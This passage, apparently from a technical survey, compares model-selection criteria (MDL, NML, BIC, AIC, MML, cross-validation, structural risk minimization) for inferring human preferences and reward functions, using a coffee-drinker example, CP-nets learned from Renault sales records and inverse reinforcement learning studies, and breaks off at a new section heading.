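A vaguer prior favors model 1. If each utility gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10 noise levels, model 1's lead rises from 0.2 bits to 2.3, and with a range of −100 to 100 it rises to 5.6. Widening the prior puts more of each parameter's probability on values that fit badly, and model 2 has one more parameter. A flat prior over all possible gaps leaves the marginal likelihood undefined. Grünwald and Roos suggest using the first few choices to turn such a prior into a proper distribution and comparing the models on the rest. For a single utility gap, one choice of coffee and one of tea are enough, and they turn the flat prior into a uniform prior on the probability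 of choosing coffee.

With the Jeffreys prior, the Bayesian marginal likelihood totals are 185.0 and 185.8 bits, within 0.15 bits of the NML totals. Grünwald and Roos report that, for a large family of models that includes this one, the difference vanishes as the sample grows.

### BIC and what it leaves out

For large samples, the marginal likelihood has a simple approximation:

−log₂ p(x | M) ≈ −log₂ p(x | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + ½ log₂ |I(θ̂)| − log₂ w(θ̂)

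As n grows, the fit term grows in proportion to n and the second term grows with its logarithm, while the last two terms settle down to constants. Dropping everything that stays constant leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC in bits = −log₂ p(x | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n

Textbooks write BIC as −2 ln p(x | θ̂) + k ln n, which is −log₂ p(x | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n multiplied by 2 ln 2. Gideon Schwarz derived it from Bayesian model selection in 1978, and Rissanen derived the same formula from a two-part code that year. The leading penalty of NML, prequential coding and MML is also (k/2) log₂ n, so with a fixed list of well-behaved models and enough data, they all select the same model as BIC.

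BIC drops terms that still matter with 200 choices. It leaves out the prior and the Fisher information at the best fit. Compared with NML, it leaves out the integral, which reflects the model's functional form, or how its parameters enter the equation. Under the uniform prior, including the prior and Fisher information would reduce model 1's penalty by 0.2 bits and model 2's by 1.4. BIC adds 3.8 bits for the second parameter, while the marginal likelihood it approximates adds 2.6. The approximation would be close for a prior that is centred on the best fit and carries about as much information as one choice. For model 1, that prior is a bell curve over the utility gap with a standard deviation of about twice the noise level.

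The error is much larger when the number of parameters is not small compared with the number of choices. A model with a separate gap for each day has 100 parameters and only two cups to estimate each one. Its BIC penalty is 382 bits, while its parametric complexity is 100 × 1.32 = 132 bits. This is why Grünwald objects to the claim that MDL and BIC are the same. He adds that BIC often performs poorly in practice because it ignores functional form.

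### Equal parameter counts, unequal flexibility

Psychologists met the problem of functional form when they compared mathematical models of the mind. Pitt, Myung and Zhang (2002), in *Toward a Method of Selecting Among Computational Models of Cognition*, ask how researchers should decide among such models, and Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, propose MDL for the purpose. The standard demonstration comes from an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt that Grünwald describes. It compares two laws relating the physical strength of a stimulus, such as the intensity of a light, to how strong it seems:

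Stevens: y = a x^b + noise

Fechner: y = a ln(x + b) + noise

Fechner's law and Stevens's law both have two parameters, a and b. The researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples. AIC and BIC would choose the wrong law in the same 67%, because they give both laws the same penalty and only the fit differs. Stevens's power function can bend in more ways than Fechner's logarithm, so it fits more of the noise. NML penalizes this extra flexibility, because the integral in its penalty is larger for Stevens's law. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, attribute such noise to imprecise measurement, differences between participants and changes in their performance over time.

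Economists use both of these shapes for the utility of money, so the same problem exists in preference inference. A simpler example is a version of model 1 in which the person likes coffee at least as much as tea. It still has one parameter, so AIC and BIC give it the same penalty as model 1. Its parametric complexity is 3.28 bits instead of 4.20, because it can't fit records in which tea is the clear favourite. An analyst with good grounds for this restriction can therefore reduce the complexity penalty by 0.9 bits.

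### AIC and cross-validation

Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion (AIC), published in 1973, estimates how well the fitted model would encode new data. A fitted parameter adapts partly to noise. On average this makes the observed choices 0.72 bits shorter than they would be under the true value, and makes a new set of the same size 0.72 bits longer. The fit is therefore too optimistic by 1.44 bits per parameter, and AIC adds this amount back:

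AIC in bits = −log₂ p(x | θ̂) + k/ln 2

AIC is usually written as −2 ln p(x | θ̂) + 2k. It depends only on the best fit and the number of parameters, k. The 2k correction assumes that the model is at least approximately right.

Cross-validation estimates the same quantity by testing each model directly. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one choice, fits the model to the others, encodes the missing choice with the fitted values, and repeats this for every choice. For model 1, removing a coffee leaves 135 coffees in 199 cups to estimate from, and removing a tea leaves 63 teas in 199. The totals are 182.3 bits for model 1 and 181.4 for model 2, the same as AIC to one decimal place.

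Cross-validation resembles prequential coding, but its forecasts can use later choices as well as earlier ones, so each forecast draws on almost the whole record. A prequential total includes the poor forecasts from the first few days, which produce the (k/2) log₂ n term that AIC and cross-validation lack.

| Criterion | Model 1 (bits) | Model 2 (bits) | Penalty for the second parameter | Choice |
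|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 182.3 | 181.4 | 1.44 | Model 2 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 182.3 | 181.4 | 1.48 | Model 2 |
| Marginal likelihood, uniform priors | 184.5 | 184.7 | 2.64 | Model 1 |
| MML | 184.7 | 185.2 | 2.82 | Model 1 |
| NML | 185.1 | 185.9 | 3.25 | Model 1 |
| BIC | 184.7 | 186.1 | 3.82 | Model 1 |

Only differences within a row matter. AIC's totals are lower because AIC isn't the length of a complete message, so its total of 182.3 isn't evidence that AIC describes the choices better than MML does.

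The second parameter improves the fit by 2.40 bits, which is more than AIC's penalty of 1.44 bits but less than every penalty that grows with the sample size. AIC is therefore the only one of the five formulas that selects model 2. Cross-validation also selects it, because it estimates the same quantity as AIC. But no row gives either model an advantage of more than 1.4 bits, so an analyst could reasonably report that the record doesn't settle whether the person's taste changes during the day.

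### Finding the true model or predicting best

If the coffee drinker's taste is constant, AIC will choose model 2 about 16% of the time, and collecting more data won't reduce this figure. BIC makes the same mistake about 2% of the time with 200 choices and 1% with 800. Statisticians call a method consistent if its probability of choosing the true model approaches 1 as data accumulate. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) describes BIC and Bayesian model selection as generally consistent, but sometimes slower to learn to predict than AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation, which can be inconsistent.

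Supporters of AIC can answer that nobody's taste is exactly the same in the morning and the evening, so the simple model is never strictly true and consistency is irrelevant. They can also compare the effects of the two mistakes. An unnecessary parameter estimated from n choices adds an average of 0.72 bits to the next n choices, however large n is. Leaving out a real difference between 0.74 and 0.62 adds 2.4 bits to every 200 choices.

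Grünwald doesn't assume a true model either, but he keeps consistency as a sanity check. If a method fails even when one of its models is exactly right, there is little reason to trust it when all of them are wrong. He also defends using simple models for small samples, whether or not the world is simple. Preference inference gives another reason to be cautious about adding parameters, because the parameter is often the finding itself. A spurious evening effect barely harms a café's sales forecasts, but a researcher who uses it to report that people's tastes weaken in the evening has reported something false.

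Bayesian methods learn slowly because of what van Erven and colleagues call the catch-up phenomenon. Suppose the real probabilities are 0.74 and 0.62, and the analyst uses the prequential forecasts described earlier. After about a month, model 2 forecasts the next cup better on average. But it built up a deficit while learning two parameters, and its running total doesn't catch up until about day 70. Until then, the other model has the better total even though it now forecasts worse.

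Their remedy, the switch distribution, is a code that can use one model's forecasts at first and another's later. They report that, under broad conditions, it is consistent and also learns to predict at the best possible rate, and they conclude that it resolves the dilemma. Eleven years later, Grünwald and Roos more cautiously described the method as combining "almost the best of AIC and BIC". It helps most when the analyst must keep forecasting as the choices arrive. An analyst with one small, finished data set still has to decide which mistake would be worse.

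### MML against MDL

MML and MDL choose the same model for the coffee drinker, and Grünwald says they often give similar results in practice. MML minimizes the expected message length under a prior that represents the analyst's beliefs, whereas NML minimizes the worst-case regret and needs no beliefs about the person.

Grünwald objects to putting priors on models that the analyst already knows are wrong. Few people think a logit rule with one utility gap describes anybody exactly, yet a strict Bayesian who puts a prior on that gap is certain that one of its values is true. MDL avoids this problem even with the same prior, because in MDL the prior is a tool for making short codes.

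Proponents of MML reply that analysts often know something useful and should use it. Makalic and Schmidt say that MDL doesn't allow prior information, although they acknowledge that luckiness functions have changed what it can do. In the coffee drinker example, an analyst who expects evening tastes to stay close to morning ones prefers model 2 under MML. With a luckiness function, an MDL analyst can now favour such cases too. Grünwald and Roos concede that the choice of function often contains a subjective element. To them, an analyst who assigns a large value hopes that a simple model will already predict well, whereas one who assigns a large prior probability believes that the model is true. The disagreement about priors is therefore smaller than it was when MDL required all parameter values to be treated alike.

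The other dispute is about whether the code should name a single model. MML's two-part message does, while NML and the marginal likelihood encode the choices with the class as a whole, which is more efficient. The marginal likelihood is 0.25 bits shorter than the MML message for model 1 and 0.45 bits shorter for model 2. Grünwald and Roos argue that 30 years of work have produced no conceptual or mathematical reason to need two-part codes.

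MML can be defended on the ground that people often need a single answer. Grünwald himself gives the example of evolutionary trees, where an average of several different trees is almost impossible to interpret. A recommender system or a policy analysis may also need one utility function. The usual Bayesian shortcut is to take the most probable parameter value, but the result depends on the scale used for the parameter. Suppose a person takes coffee in 9 of 10 observed choices. With a uniform prior on the coffee probability, the most probable value is 0.9, which corresponds to a utility gap of 2.20. If the analyst uses the same prior and data but works with the distribution over utility gaps, the most probable gap is 1.61. The Wallace-Freeman estimate of the gap is 1.85 on either scale.

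MDL can also choose a single set of parameter values by maximizing p(x | θ)v(θ), which is ordinary maximum likelihood when v is constant. Maximum likelihood also gives 2.20 on either scale, so invariance alone doesn't favour MML. The case for MML is strongest when the analyst has a prior they can defend and must report a single utility function. If the aim is to compare model classes, or to forecast the next choice by averaging over parameters, the extra length of the two-part message doesn't help the analyst.

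### What counts as the sample size

BIC requires the analyst to supply n, and with choice data the right number is often unclear. The coffee drinker's record covers 200 cups over 100 days. Counting days instead of cups changes the BIC totals to 184.2 and 185.1 bits, which cuts model 1's lead from 1.4 bits to 0.9. One argument for counting days is that each of model 2's parameters depends on only 100 cups. NML, MML and the marginal likelihood don't require this choice because they work from the likelihood itself, which is the same whether the analyst counts cups or days.

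The difference is larger when many people each answer many questions. Suppose 50 people answer 20 questions each. A parameter for one person's taste depends on that person's 20 answers. The average taste of the population depends on all 1,000 answers, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of people, m is the number of answers from each, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 answers are worth about 149 independent ones. BIC's penalty for the population average then falls from 5.0 bits to 3.6.

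Dependence between answers can also distort the fit. Someone who answers a repeated question from memory isn't making a new choice each time, but a model that assumes independence counts every repetition as new evidence. The apparent improvement in fit from an extra parameter grows with each repetition, and no choice of n in the penalty corrects this. Every criterion here that uses the likelihood has this problem, so the remedy is to include memory or habit in the choice model.

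### Matching the criterion to the choices

For repeated choices among a few options, NML is practical and doesn't require a prior. Makalic and Schmidt point to an algorithm that computes its complexity term for counts in time proportional to the sample size. NML is harder to use when options have many features, because the complexity term then sums over every possible set of answers to the questionnaire. If earlier studies supply a credible prior, the marginal likelihood or MML can use it, and MML also gives the single set of utilities that many applications need. BIC is a reasonable shortcut when there are a few well-identified parameters and many independent answers.

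AIC and cross-validation are better suited to forecasting. Cross-validation also lets the analyst choose what to leave out. Removing single answers tests forecasts for people already in the data, while removing all of one person's answers tests forecasts for somebody new. Prequential coding suits choices that arrive in sequence, and it still works for neural networks, where the other code lengths are hard to compute.

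Freeing the noise level in model 1 adds a redundant parameter, one that allows no new choice probabilities. If the analyst counts it, AIC's penalty rises by 1.4 bits and BIC's by 3.8. The NML complexity stays at 4.20 bits because the model can fit exactly the same records as before, so NML scores the two versions equally on every possible record.

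## Choosing which features and interactions enter the utility function

The two models of the coffee drinker differ by one parameter, and the analyst had both in mind before looking at the record. Usually the analyst starts with a long list of features that might matter, such as price, brand, weekday and weather, and must decide which ones enter the utility function and which ones interact. A complete message must encode this structure before any parameter values, and that part of the message gets longer as the list of candidates grows.

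### Naming the structure

Suppose the analyst has 20 yes/no features that each split the 200 cups in half, and none of them affects the person's choices. Like time of day, each has an 8% chance of producing a 12-cup gap by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 80%. An analyst who searches the whole list and penalizes the best-fitting feature for only one extra parameter will therefore often report an effect that doesn't exist.

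A code that names the feature corrects for the search. If there are q candidates and k of them enter the model, then

bits for the structure = bits to state k + log₂(q choose k)

Identifying one feature out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, and encoding its parameter under minimum message length (MML) takes another 2.8. Including a feature selected this way is therefore justified only if it shortens the encoding of the choices by more than 7.1 bits. Time of day shortened it by 2.4 bits, too few to justify including it.

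Whether the structure code favours small models depends on the prior over structures. If all subsets of the 20 features are equally likely, each takes 20 bits to name, including the empty one, so the code doesn't favour small models. If every number of features from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the empty structure takes 4.4 bits and a structure with ten features takes 21.9.

A utility function that adds separate weights for drink and milk can't represent a person who takes milk in tea but not in coffee, because the value of milk to that person depends on the drink. Including such interactions greatly increases the number of possible terms. Twenty yes/no features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a utility function with a separate number for every combination of feature values would need more than a million numbers.

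A generalized additive utility function is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a small group of features, and the groups may overlap. With ten yes/no features, a full table of utilities has 1,024 entries, while a sum over nine overlapping pairs needs at most 36. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, learn the groups from a database of partly elicited utility functions. They treat each person's utility for an outcome as a draw from a distribution over the population, and search for the grouping with the best Bayesian score. The learned structure and distribution then let an interviewer estimate a new person's utilities from far fewer questions. They tested the method on synthetic data and on real utility functions from prenatal diagnosis.

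### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network (CP-net) represents interactions without numbers. It is a graph with one node for each attribute of the options. An arrow from one attribute (the parent) to another means that the preferred value of the second depends on the value of the first. Each attribute has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values, with all other attributes held fixed.

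If a person prefers coffee to tea, prefers coffee black, and prefers tea with milk, a CP-net over the attributes drink and milk has an arrow from drink to milk, because the preference about milk depends on the drink. This network ranks all four options, from best to worst: black coffee, coffee with milk, tea with milk, black tea. CP-nets often leave some pairs unranked. If the person preferred both drinks black, there would be no arrow, and the network wouldn't rank coffee with milk against black tea.

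Gimenez and Mengin (2024), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, use MDL to learn such networks from sales records. They assume that buyers are more likely to buy options they rank higher, but that advertising, special offers or shortages sometimes lead them to buy something else. Their code describes each purchase by listing its exceptions to the preferences in the network. The receiver goes through the attributes, parents before children, and fills in the preferred value unless the message lists a different one. Suppose the network ranks coffee above tea, and prefers coffee black but tea with milk. Black coffee then needs no exceptions, and tea with milk needs only one, for the tea, because milk is the preferred value once the drink is tea.

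For a record D of purchases with n attributes, the code length is

L(D | network) = Σ [L_N(e) + log₂(n choose e) + Σ log₂(|X| − 1)]

The outer sum runs over the purchases, and e is the number of exceptions in a purchase. The first term counts the bits that encode e, the second those that encode which attributes are exceptions, and the third those that encode their values. |X| is the number of values that attribute X can take, including the preferred value, which an exception cannot take. L_N is the length of Rissanen's universal code for whole numbers, which can encode arbitrarily large numbers. The code takes 1.52 bits for 1, 2.52 for 2 and 3.77 for 3. The figures below use the code shifted by one so that it can also encode zero.

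| Option | Exceptions with the arrow | Bits with the arrow | Bits without the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black coffee | none | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Coffee with milk | milk | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Tea with milk | tea | 3.52 | 3.77 |
| Black tea | tea, black | 3.77 | 3.52 |

The network has its own code length:

L(network) = L_N(n) + Σ [L_N(p) + log₂(n − 1 choose p) + c log₂|X|]

This sum runs over the attributes, where p is the number of parents of attribute X and c is the number of combinations of the parents' values. The last term specifies one preferred value for each combination. It omits the ranking of the other values because, as Gimenez and Mengin show in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* (2023), the best way to complete a partly specified option depends only on the preferred values. The score therefore provides no evidence about whether a buyer's second-choice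 colour is red or blue.

In the example, the arrow adds 2 bits to the network. It saves a quarter of a bit on each tea with milk and adds a quarter of a bit on each tea without, so it shortens the total message once the record contains at least nine more teas with milk than without.

Every code implies probabilities, so this one is also a choice model, but it has no noise level to fit. It encodes black coffee in 1.52 bits, which implies a probability of 0.35, whether people buy it half the time or almost always. The four implied probabilities add up to only 0.6, because the whole-number code reserves codewords for lists of exceptions longer than two. The code is good enough for comparing networks, but its implied probabilities are poor estimates of how often people buy each option.

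### Searching for the network

Gimenez and Mengin search by hill climbing, which can start from a network with no arrows. At each step, the algorithm considers every network that differs by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow, and discards those with cycles. For each remaining network, it refits the tables by ranking the values by how often they occur with each combination of parent values. It then moves to the network with the shortest total message, and stops when no change shortens the message. It keeps a list of recent moves to avoid cycling through the same networks.

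This search may miss the best network, but there is probably no efficient exact method. For their theoretical results, Gimenez and Mengin replace the full message length with a simpler score, the average share of attributes that are exceptions. They prove that finding the acyclic network that minimizes this score is NP-complete. The proof starts from another hard problem, removing as few arrows as possible from a directed graph so that no cycles remain. They construct a set of purchases in which each arrow of that graph would also be a useful arrow in the CP-net. The best acyclic CP-net keeps as many of these arrows as possible, so the ones it leaves out are the ones to remove from the graph.

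They also bound the number of purchases the learner needs. If no attribute has more than k parents or d values, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best network for the sample has a score within ε of the target network's when the number of purchases is at least

(2d^(2k) / ε²) × [ln(2/δ) + k ln(d(n + 1))]

The printed formula subtracts ln 2, but the derivation adds it. The number of purchases required depends only logarithmically on the number of attributes, which is why the paper describes the requirement as low. The number of parents per attribute matters much more. With 48 yes/no attributes, an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 26,000 purchases with one parent per attribute and 165,000 with two. Doubling the number of attributes would raise the two-parent figure by only 11%.

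### Renault's sales records

Renault supplied three sales histories, each covering one car model over 12 months. Gimenez and Mengin learned networks from 80% of each history and tested them on the rest by simulating a customer who configures a car online. The program takes the attributes in a random order and recommends a value for each, given the values the buyer actually chose for the earlier attributes. A recommendation is correct if it matches what the buyer chose.

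They also divided each history into three clusters of similar cars and learned a separate network for each, because one network may not suit buyers with very different tastes. During configuration, the program can choose a network at random, use the one for the cluster whose centre is closest to the partly configured car, or use the one that gives the completed car the fewest exceptions.

| Method | "Small": 27,088 cars, 48 attributes | "Medium": 14,786 cars, 44 attributes | "Big": 17,715 cars, 87 attributes |
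|---|---|---|---|
| One network, hill climbing with MDL | 84.71% | 87.16% | 91.14% |
| One network, converted from a Bayesian network | 84.77% | 87.13% | 90.10% |
| One network, converted and then improved by hill climbing | 85.41% | 87.27% | 90.80% |
| Three networks, chosen at random | 63.37% | 69.63% | 75.37% |
| Three networks, closest cluster | 87.36% | 86.93% | 91.67% |
| Three networks, fewest exceptions | 88.43% | 88.91% | 92.78% |

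A Bayesian network is a graph with a table of probabilities for each attribute, whereas a CP-net has rankings. To convert a Bayesian network into a CP-net, the analyst ranks each attribute's values by their probability. Bayesian networks learned through a search that used BIC, then converted, were almost as accurate as the CP-nets learned with the purpose-built preference code. The gap was at most 0.06 percentage points on two histories and about one point on the third, which gives little reason to think that the preference code finds structure that an ordinary probability model would miss. Unconverted Bayesian networks were more accurate than the CP-nets on the small and medium histories, but they were up to 100 times slower and did not finish within 72 hours on the large one. The CP-nets made each recommendation within 3 milliseconds.

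The complexity penalty was also small at this scale. With 48 attributes, a first arrow into a yes/no attribute from another yes/no attribute adds 7.6 bits to the network, while a single exception in one car adds 6.6 bits. With thousands of cars, even a weak dependence can justify an arrow. The penalty mainly limits the number of parents per attribute, because an attribute with ten yes/no parents would need 1,024 preferred values.

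These networks describe the preferences of a group of buyers. Each buyer contributes one car, and the records contain nothing about the buyers, so a value counts as preferred if it is common among similar cars. Earlier methods for learning CP-nets used comparisons between pairs of options, which one person can supply. Sellers rarely store such comparisons, and collecting them takes the customer's time.

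### Structural risk minimization for reward functions

Most methods for inverse reinforcement learning assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, and estimate only the weights. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) also chooses among several classes of reward function. Structural risk minimization, which comes from statistical learning theory, minimizes the sum of the empirical risk, a measure of misfit, and a penalty for the richness of the class.

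Their measure of misfit relies on a property of optimal behaviour. If a policy is the best one for a reward function, small changes to the policy's parameters can't increase the expected total reward, so the gradient of that total is zero. For a candidate reward function r, they estimate the gradient from each observed sequence of states and actions:

gradient = Σ_t ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t) × Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^(k − t) r(s_k, a_k)

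Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the action at time t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly rewards lose value with delay. The empirical risk is the average size of this gradient over the M observed sequences. A reward of zero everywhere would also make the gradient zero, so for weighted sums the method requires non-negative weights that add up to 1. Because the weights cannot be negative, the analyst must know in advance whether each feature is desirable or undesirable.

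The penalty is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Give each observation a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose values match the signs most closely. The complexity is the average match over all random signs. A class with a single function can't adapt to the signs, so its complexity is zero. For weighted sums, Qu and colleagues show that the complexity at each time step is at most

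(1/√M) × Σ_p Φ_p

where Φ_p is the largest size that feature p reaches in the data at that step. They convert this into a penalty on the gradient-based risk by summing over time steps, with weights that reflect the discount factor and how sharply the policy responds to its parameters.

One test of the method used a standard control problem in which the true reward is quadratic in the state and the action. There were five nested candidate classes. The first contained only linear terms, the second added quadratic terms in the state, the third added quadratic terms in the action, and the fourth and fifth added cubic terms. With 1,000 sequences, the average empirical risk over 50 runs fell until the third class and then changed little, while the penalty kept rising. The sum of risk and penalty was lowest for the third class, the correct one, and individual runs only occasionally selected the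 first or second. The test favoured the method because the true reward was among the candidates and the behaviour came from a trained controller, not a person.

### A worst-case bound and a code length

Structural risk minimization and MDL both add misfit to complexity, but a difference between two Bayesian code lengths gives the odds between two models, whereas the structural risk is part of an upper bound on error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected risk is below the sum of the empirical risk, the penalty and a further term that shrinks as M grows. This bound holds for any distribution of initial states and doesn't require a prior over reward functions. However, it is in units of gradient size and doesn't give the odds between models.

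The two penalties also shrink at different rates as the sample grows. A parameter's code length per observation falls roughly as (log n)/n, while the structural penalty falls as 1/√M. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 observations divides the first by about 60 and the second by 10. In large samples, adding a feature therefore requires a bigger improvement in fit under structural risk minimization than under the code-length penalty.

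Part of the penalty comes from how the bound is proved. Because the weights add up to 1, the best way to match random signs is to put all the weight on the feature that matches them best. The complexity is therefore an average maximum over the features, but the bound adds up all of them. For 20 single-number features of equal size, the sum is about eight times as large as a standard bound on the maximum. A different proof could therefore change which class has the lowest total, even with the same data and classes.

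### Penalties that favour zeros

Another way to limit a model is to prefer solutions in which most parameters are zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a reward function with one parameter per state. They minimize the L1 norm of the rewards (the sum of their absolute values) while requiring the expert's action in every state to be better than any alternative by at least 1. This tends to give many states a reward of exactly zero.

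The L1 penalty can also be interpreted as a code length. If each reward has a double exponential prior centred on zero, the negative log prior increases linearly with the reward's absolute value. This penalty depends on the size of the reward, while the MML penalty also depends on how precisely the data justify stating it.

Komanduru and Honorio study how many samples a learner needs to find a reward function that makes an expert's policy optimal. The learner uses these samples only to estimate where each action leads. They prove that the number needed grows as n² log(nk) for n states and k actions. It also grows as the advantage of the expert's actions shrinks. For their five-state problems, the theorem's constants give more than 100 million samples at 95% confidence. In random problems with five and seven states, their method almost always found a suitable reward function once it had enough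 samples, and Ng and Russell's earlier linear programming method did much worse. The theorem doesn't cover noisy choices, because the learner already knows the expert's policy and assumes that it is optimal.

Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2010), in *Sparse Choice Models*, seek sparsity in a population instead of a utility function, by looking for the smallest set of rankings that can account for summary data about what people prefer. Their example is an election for president of the American Psychological Association, with five candidates and 5,738 complete ballots. They obtained a model with 6 of the 120 possible rankings from a table of how often voters put each candidate in each position. The model reproduces the table with an average relative error below 7.5%. It has only five free weights, but specifying which rankings it uses takes another 32 bits.

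A sparse model can fit a summary well and still lead to the wrong decision. Farias and colleagues report that candidate 1 wins under their six rankings, as with the real ballots, when the candidate with the fewest first places is repeatedly eliminated. This result depends on reading each ranking's digits as a list of candidates from first to last, but candidate 2 would then have 27% of first places, while the table shows 14%. The rankings match the table only if each digit is the position of the corresponding candidate, and candidate 5 then wins under the same rule.

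### A shorter planning horizon

In sequential problems, the analyst can also simplify the model by assuming the person looks less far ahead. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.5% with a factor of 0.9. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a discount factor below the expert's true one often gives better results, especially when data are scarce.

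They bound the value lost by acting on the learned reward function. For N observed state-action pairs, a true discount factor γ₀ and a smaller one γ used in learning, the loss is at most

[2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √(ln(|S| |Π_γ| / δ) / 2N) + R_max (γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal for some reward function at discount factor γ. The first term represents overfitting and grows with γ. The second is the loss from not planning far enough ahead, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. An intermediate γ should therefore be best.

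The bound is too loose to determine which value of γ to use. If γ₀ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max.

Xu and colleagues' explanation for overfitting also has a gap. They argue that |Π_γ|, the number of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward function at discount factor γ, rises from 1 when γ is zero to nearly the number of all possible policies as γ approaches 1. But their definition allows any reward function with a single best action in each state. A reward of 1 for following a given policy and 0 for every other action meets this condition and makes that policy optimal at every discount factor, so |Π_γ| is the same for every γ. Lowering γ can reduce it only if the reward function is more restricted, for example if it depends on a few features of the state.

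The experiments don't depend on this argument. Xu and colleagues used four simulated grid tasks, with a true discount factor of 0.99 and two learning algorithms. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data. It was high when data were very scarce, fell sharply as data increased, and then gradually rose. They attribute the high initial value to the benefit of long-range planning, which lets the learner extend a few observed actions to nearby states. Cross-validation over 20 randomly drawn discount factors chose values that did almost as well as the best available, and better than the true one.

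These results concern imitation, so a discount factor chosen this way isn't an estimate of the person's patience, and it can distort the inferred rewards. If someone walks through a dull street to reach a park, a learner with a short horizon may have to explain the walk by assigning a reward to the street. This does no harm on the same map, but it wrongly predicts that the person would still favor the street if it no longer led to the park.

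### Features that rarely matter but matter a lot

All these methods score a feature by how much it improves the fit to observed behaviour. A feature that rarely appears in the observed choices can't improve the fit much, however strongly the person cares about it.

Suppose that on 3 of the 200 occasions the coffee contained almond milk, and the coffee drinker, who is allergic to almonds, chose tea each time. Under the marginal likelihood with uniform priors, using a separate coffee probability for these occasions shortens the message by 3.0 bits. If almond milk is one of 20 candidate features, naming it takes 4.3 bits, so the shortest message omits the feature. The selected model then assigns a 68% probability to the person choosing coffee with almond milk, and an assistant that used this model to order drinks would order that coffee.

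More data would solve this problem. If almond milk kept appearing at the same rate and the person kept refusing it, 800 choices would include 12 refusals, and the feature would save about 16 bits. But some features never vary in the data. Every car in a sales history has brakes, so including brakes as a feature would not improve a model of car buyers' preferences fitted to those sales.

The harm comes from treating the selected model as certain. The message with almond milk is only 1.3 bits longer, so if these are the only two models under consideration, there is still a 29% probability that almond milk affects the person's choices. That is enough reason to ask before serving it, but selecting the shorter model sets that probability to zero. Someone who has to act on the model should keep both versions and compare the expected harm, because code length doesn't measure how harmful a mistake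 would be.

Other penalties can put rare features at an even greater disadvantage. In Qu and colleagues' bound, a feature's penalty depends on its largest value in the data, while its benefit is averaged over all sequences. A hazard that appears in one sequence out of 1,000 therefore adds as much to the penalty as a feature of the same size that appears in all of them. With an L1 penalty, a hazard gets a reward of zero whenever the reward at the destination is enough to explain the expert's route around it. On a new map where the shortest route runs through the hazard, that route would then be the best one under the learned reward function.

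An analyst can use the prior to keep such features from being dropped. If the prior gives an ingredient like almond milk a 50% chance of mattering to the person, including it takes no more bits than leaving it out, and three refusals are enough to keep it in the model. If a feature never varies in the recorded choices, the analyst has to ask the person about it or offer choices in which it varies.

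## Separating random noise from systematic error

A choice model's theory of error can have its own parameters. They lengthen the message like any others, and an analyst can overfit with them just as easily. They can also explain the same choices as the utility function. The coffee drinker's model had one fixed noise level, so it had to treat every other pattern in the record as a taste.

### What each kind of error adds

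The simplest theory of error assumes a constant slip rate, which economists also call a trembling hand. The person chooses the option with the higher utility except on a fixed share of occasions, whatever the options are. Under the logit rule, by contrast, mistakes become rarer as the utility gap between the options grows.

The noise level can also vary. Hey (1999), in *Comparing Theories*, lists four versions: one noise level for everybody, one for each person, one for each question, and one for each combination of person and question. With 80 people and 100 questions, these need 1, 80, 100 and 8,000 parameters.

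Tying the noise to the size of the options is cheaper. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, tests a rule of this kind, which he names after Luce. The probability of choosing an option with value V₁ over one with value V₂ is

P = V₁^ε / (V₁^ε + V₂^ε)

This is the logit rule applied to the logarithms of the values. Values of 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as values of 200 and 100, so the noise grows in proportion to the stakes. The rule still has only one parameter, ε.

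A named bias is an error in a known direction. In probability weighting, a person acts as if probabilities differed from the stated ones. Drazen Prelec's one-parameter version replaces the stated probability p with exp(−(−ln p)^r). With r at 0.7, a 10% chance is treated as 17% and a 90% chance as 81%. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and slowly after that.

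| Theory of error | Parameters | Mistakes that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant slip rate | 1 | Equally common in easy and hard choices |
| Logit noise | 1, if the utilities have a fixed scale | Concentrated in close choices |
| Separate noise levels | 1 for each person or question | More frequent for some people or questions at the same utility gap |
| Luce's ratio rule | 1 | More frequent at high stakes for the same utility gap |
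| Probability weighting | 1 or 2 | Too many bets on long shots, too few on near-certainties |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1, plus whether the person foresees it | Plans that the person abandons when a temptation is close |
| False beliefs | 1 or more for each uncertain fact | Choices that would make sense if the facts were different |

### What repeated questions reveal

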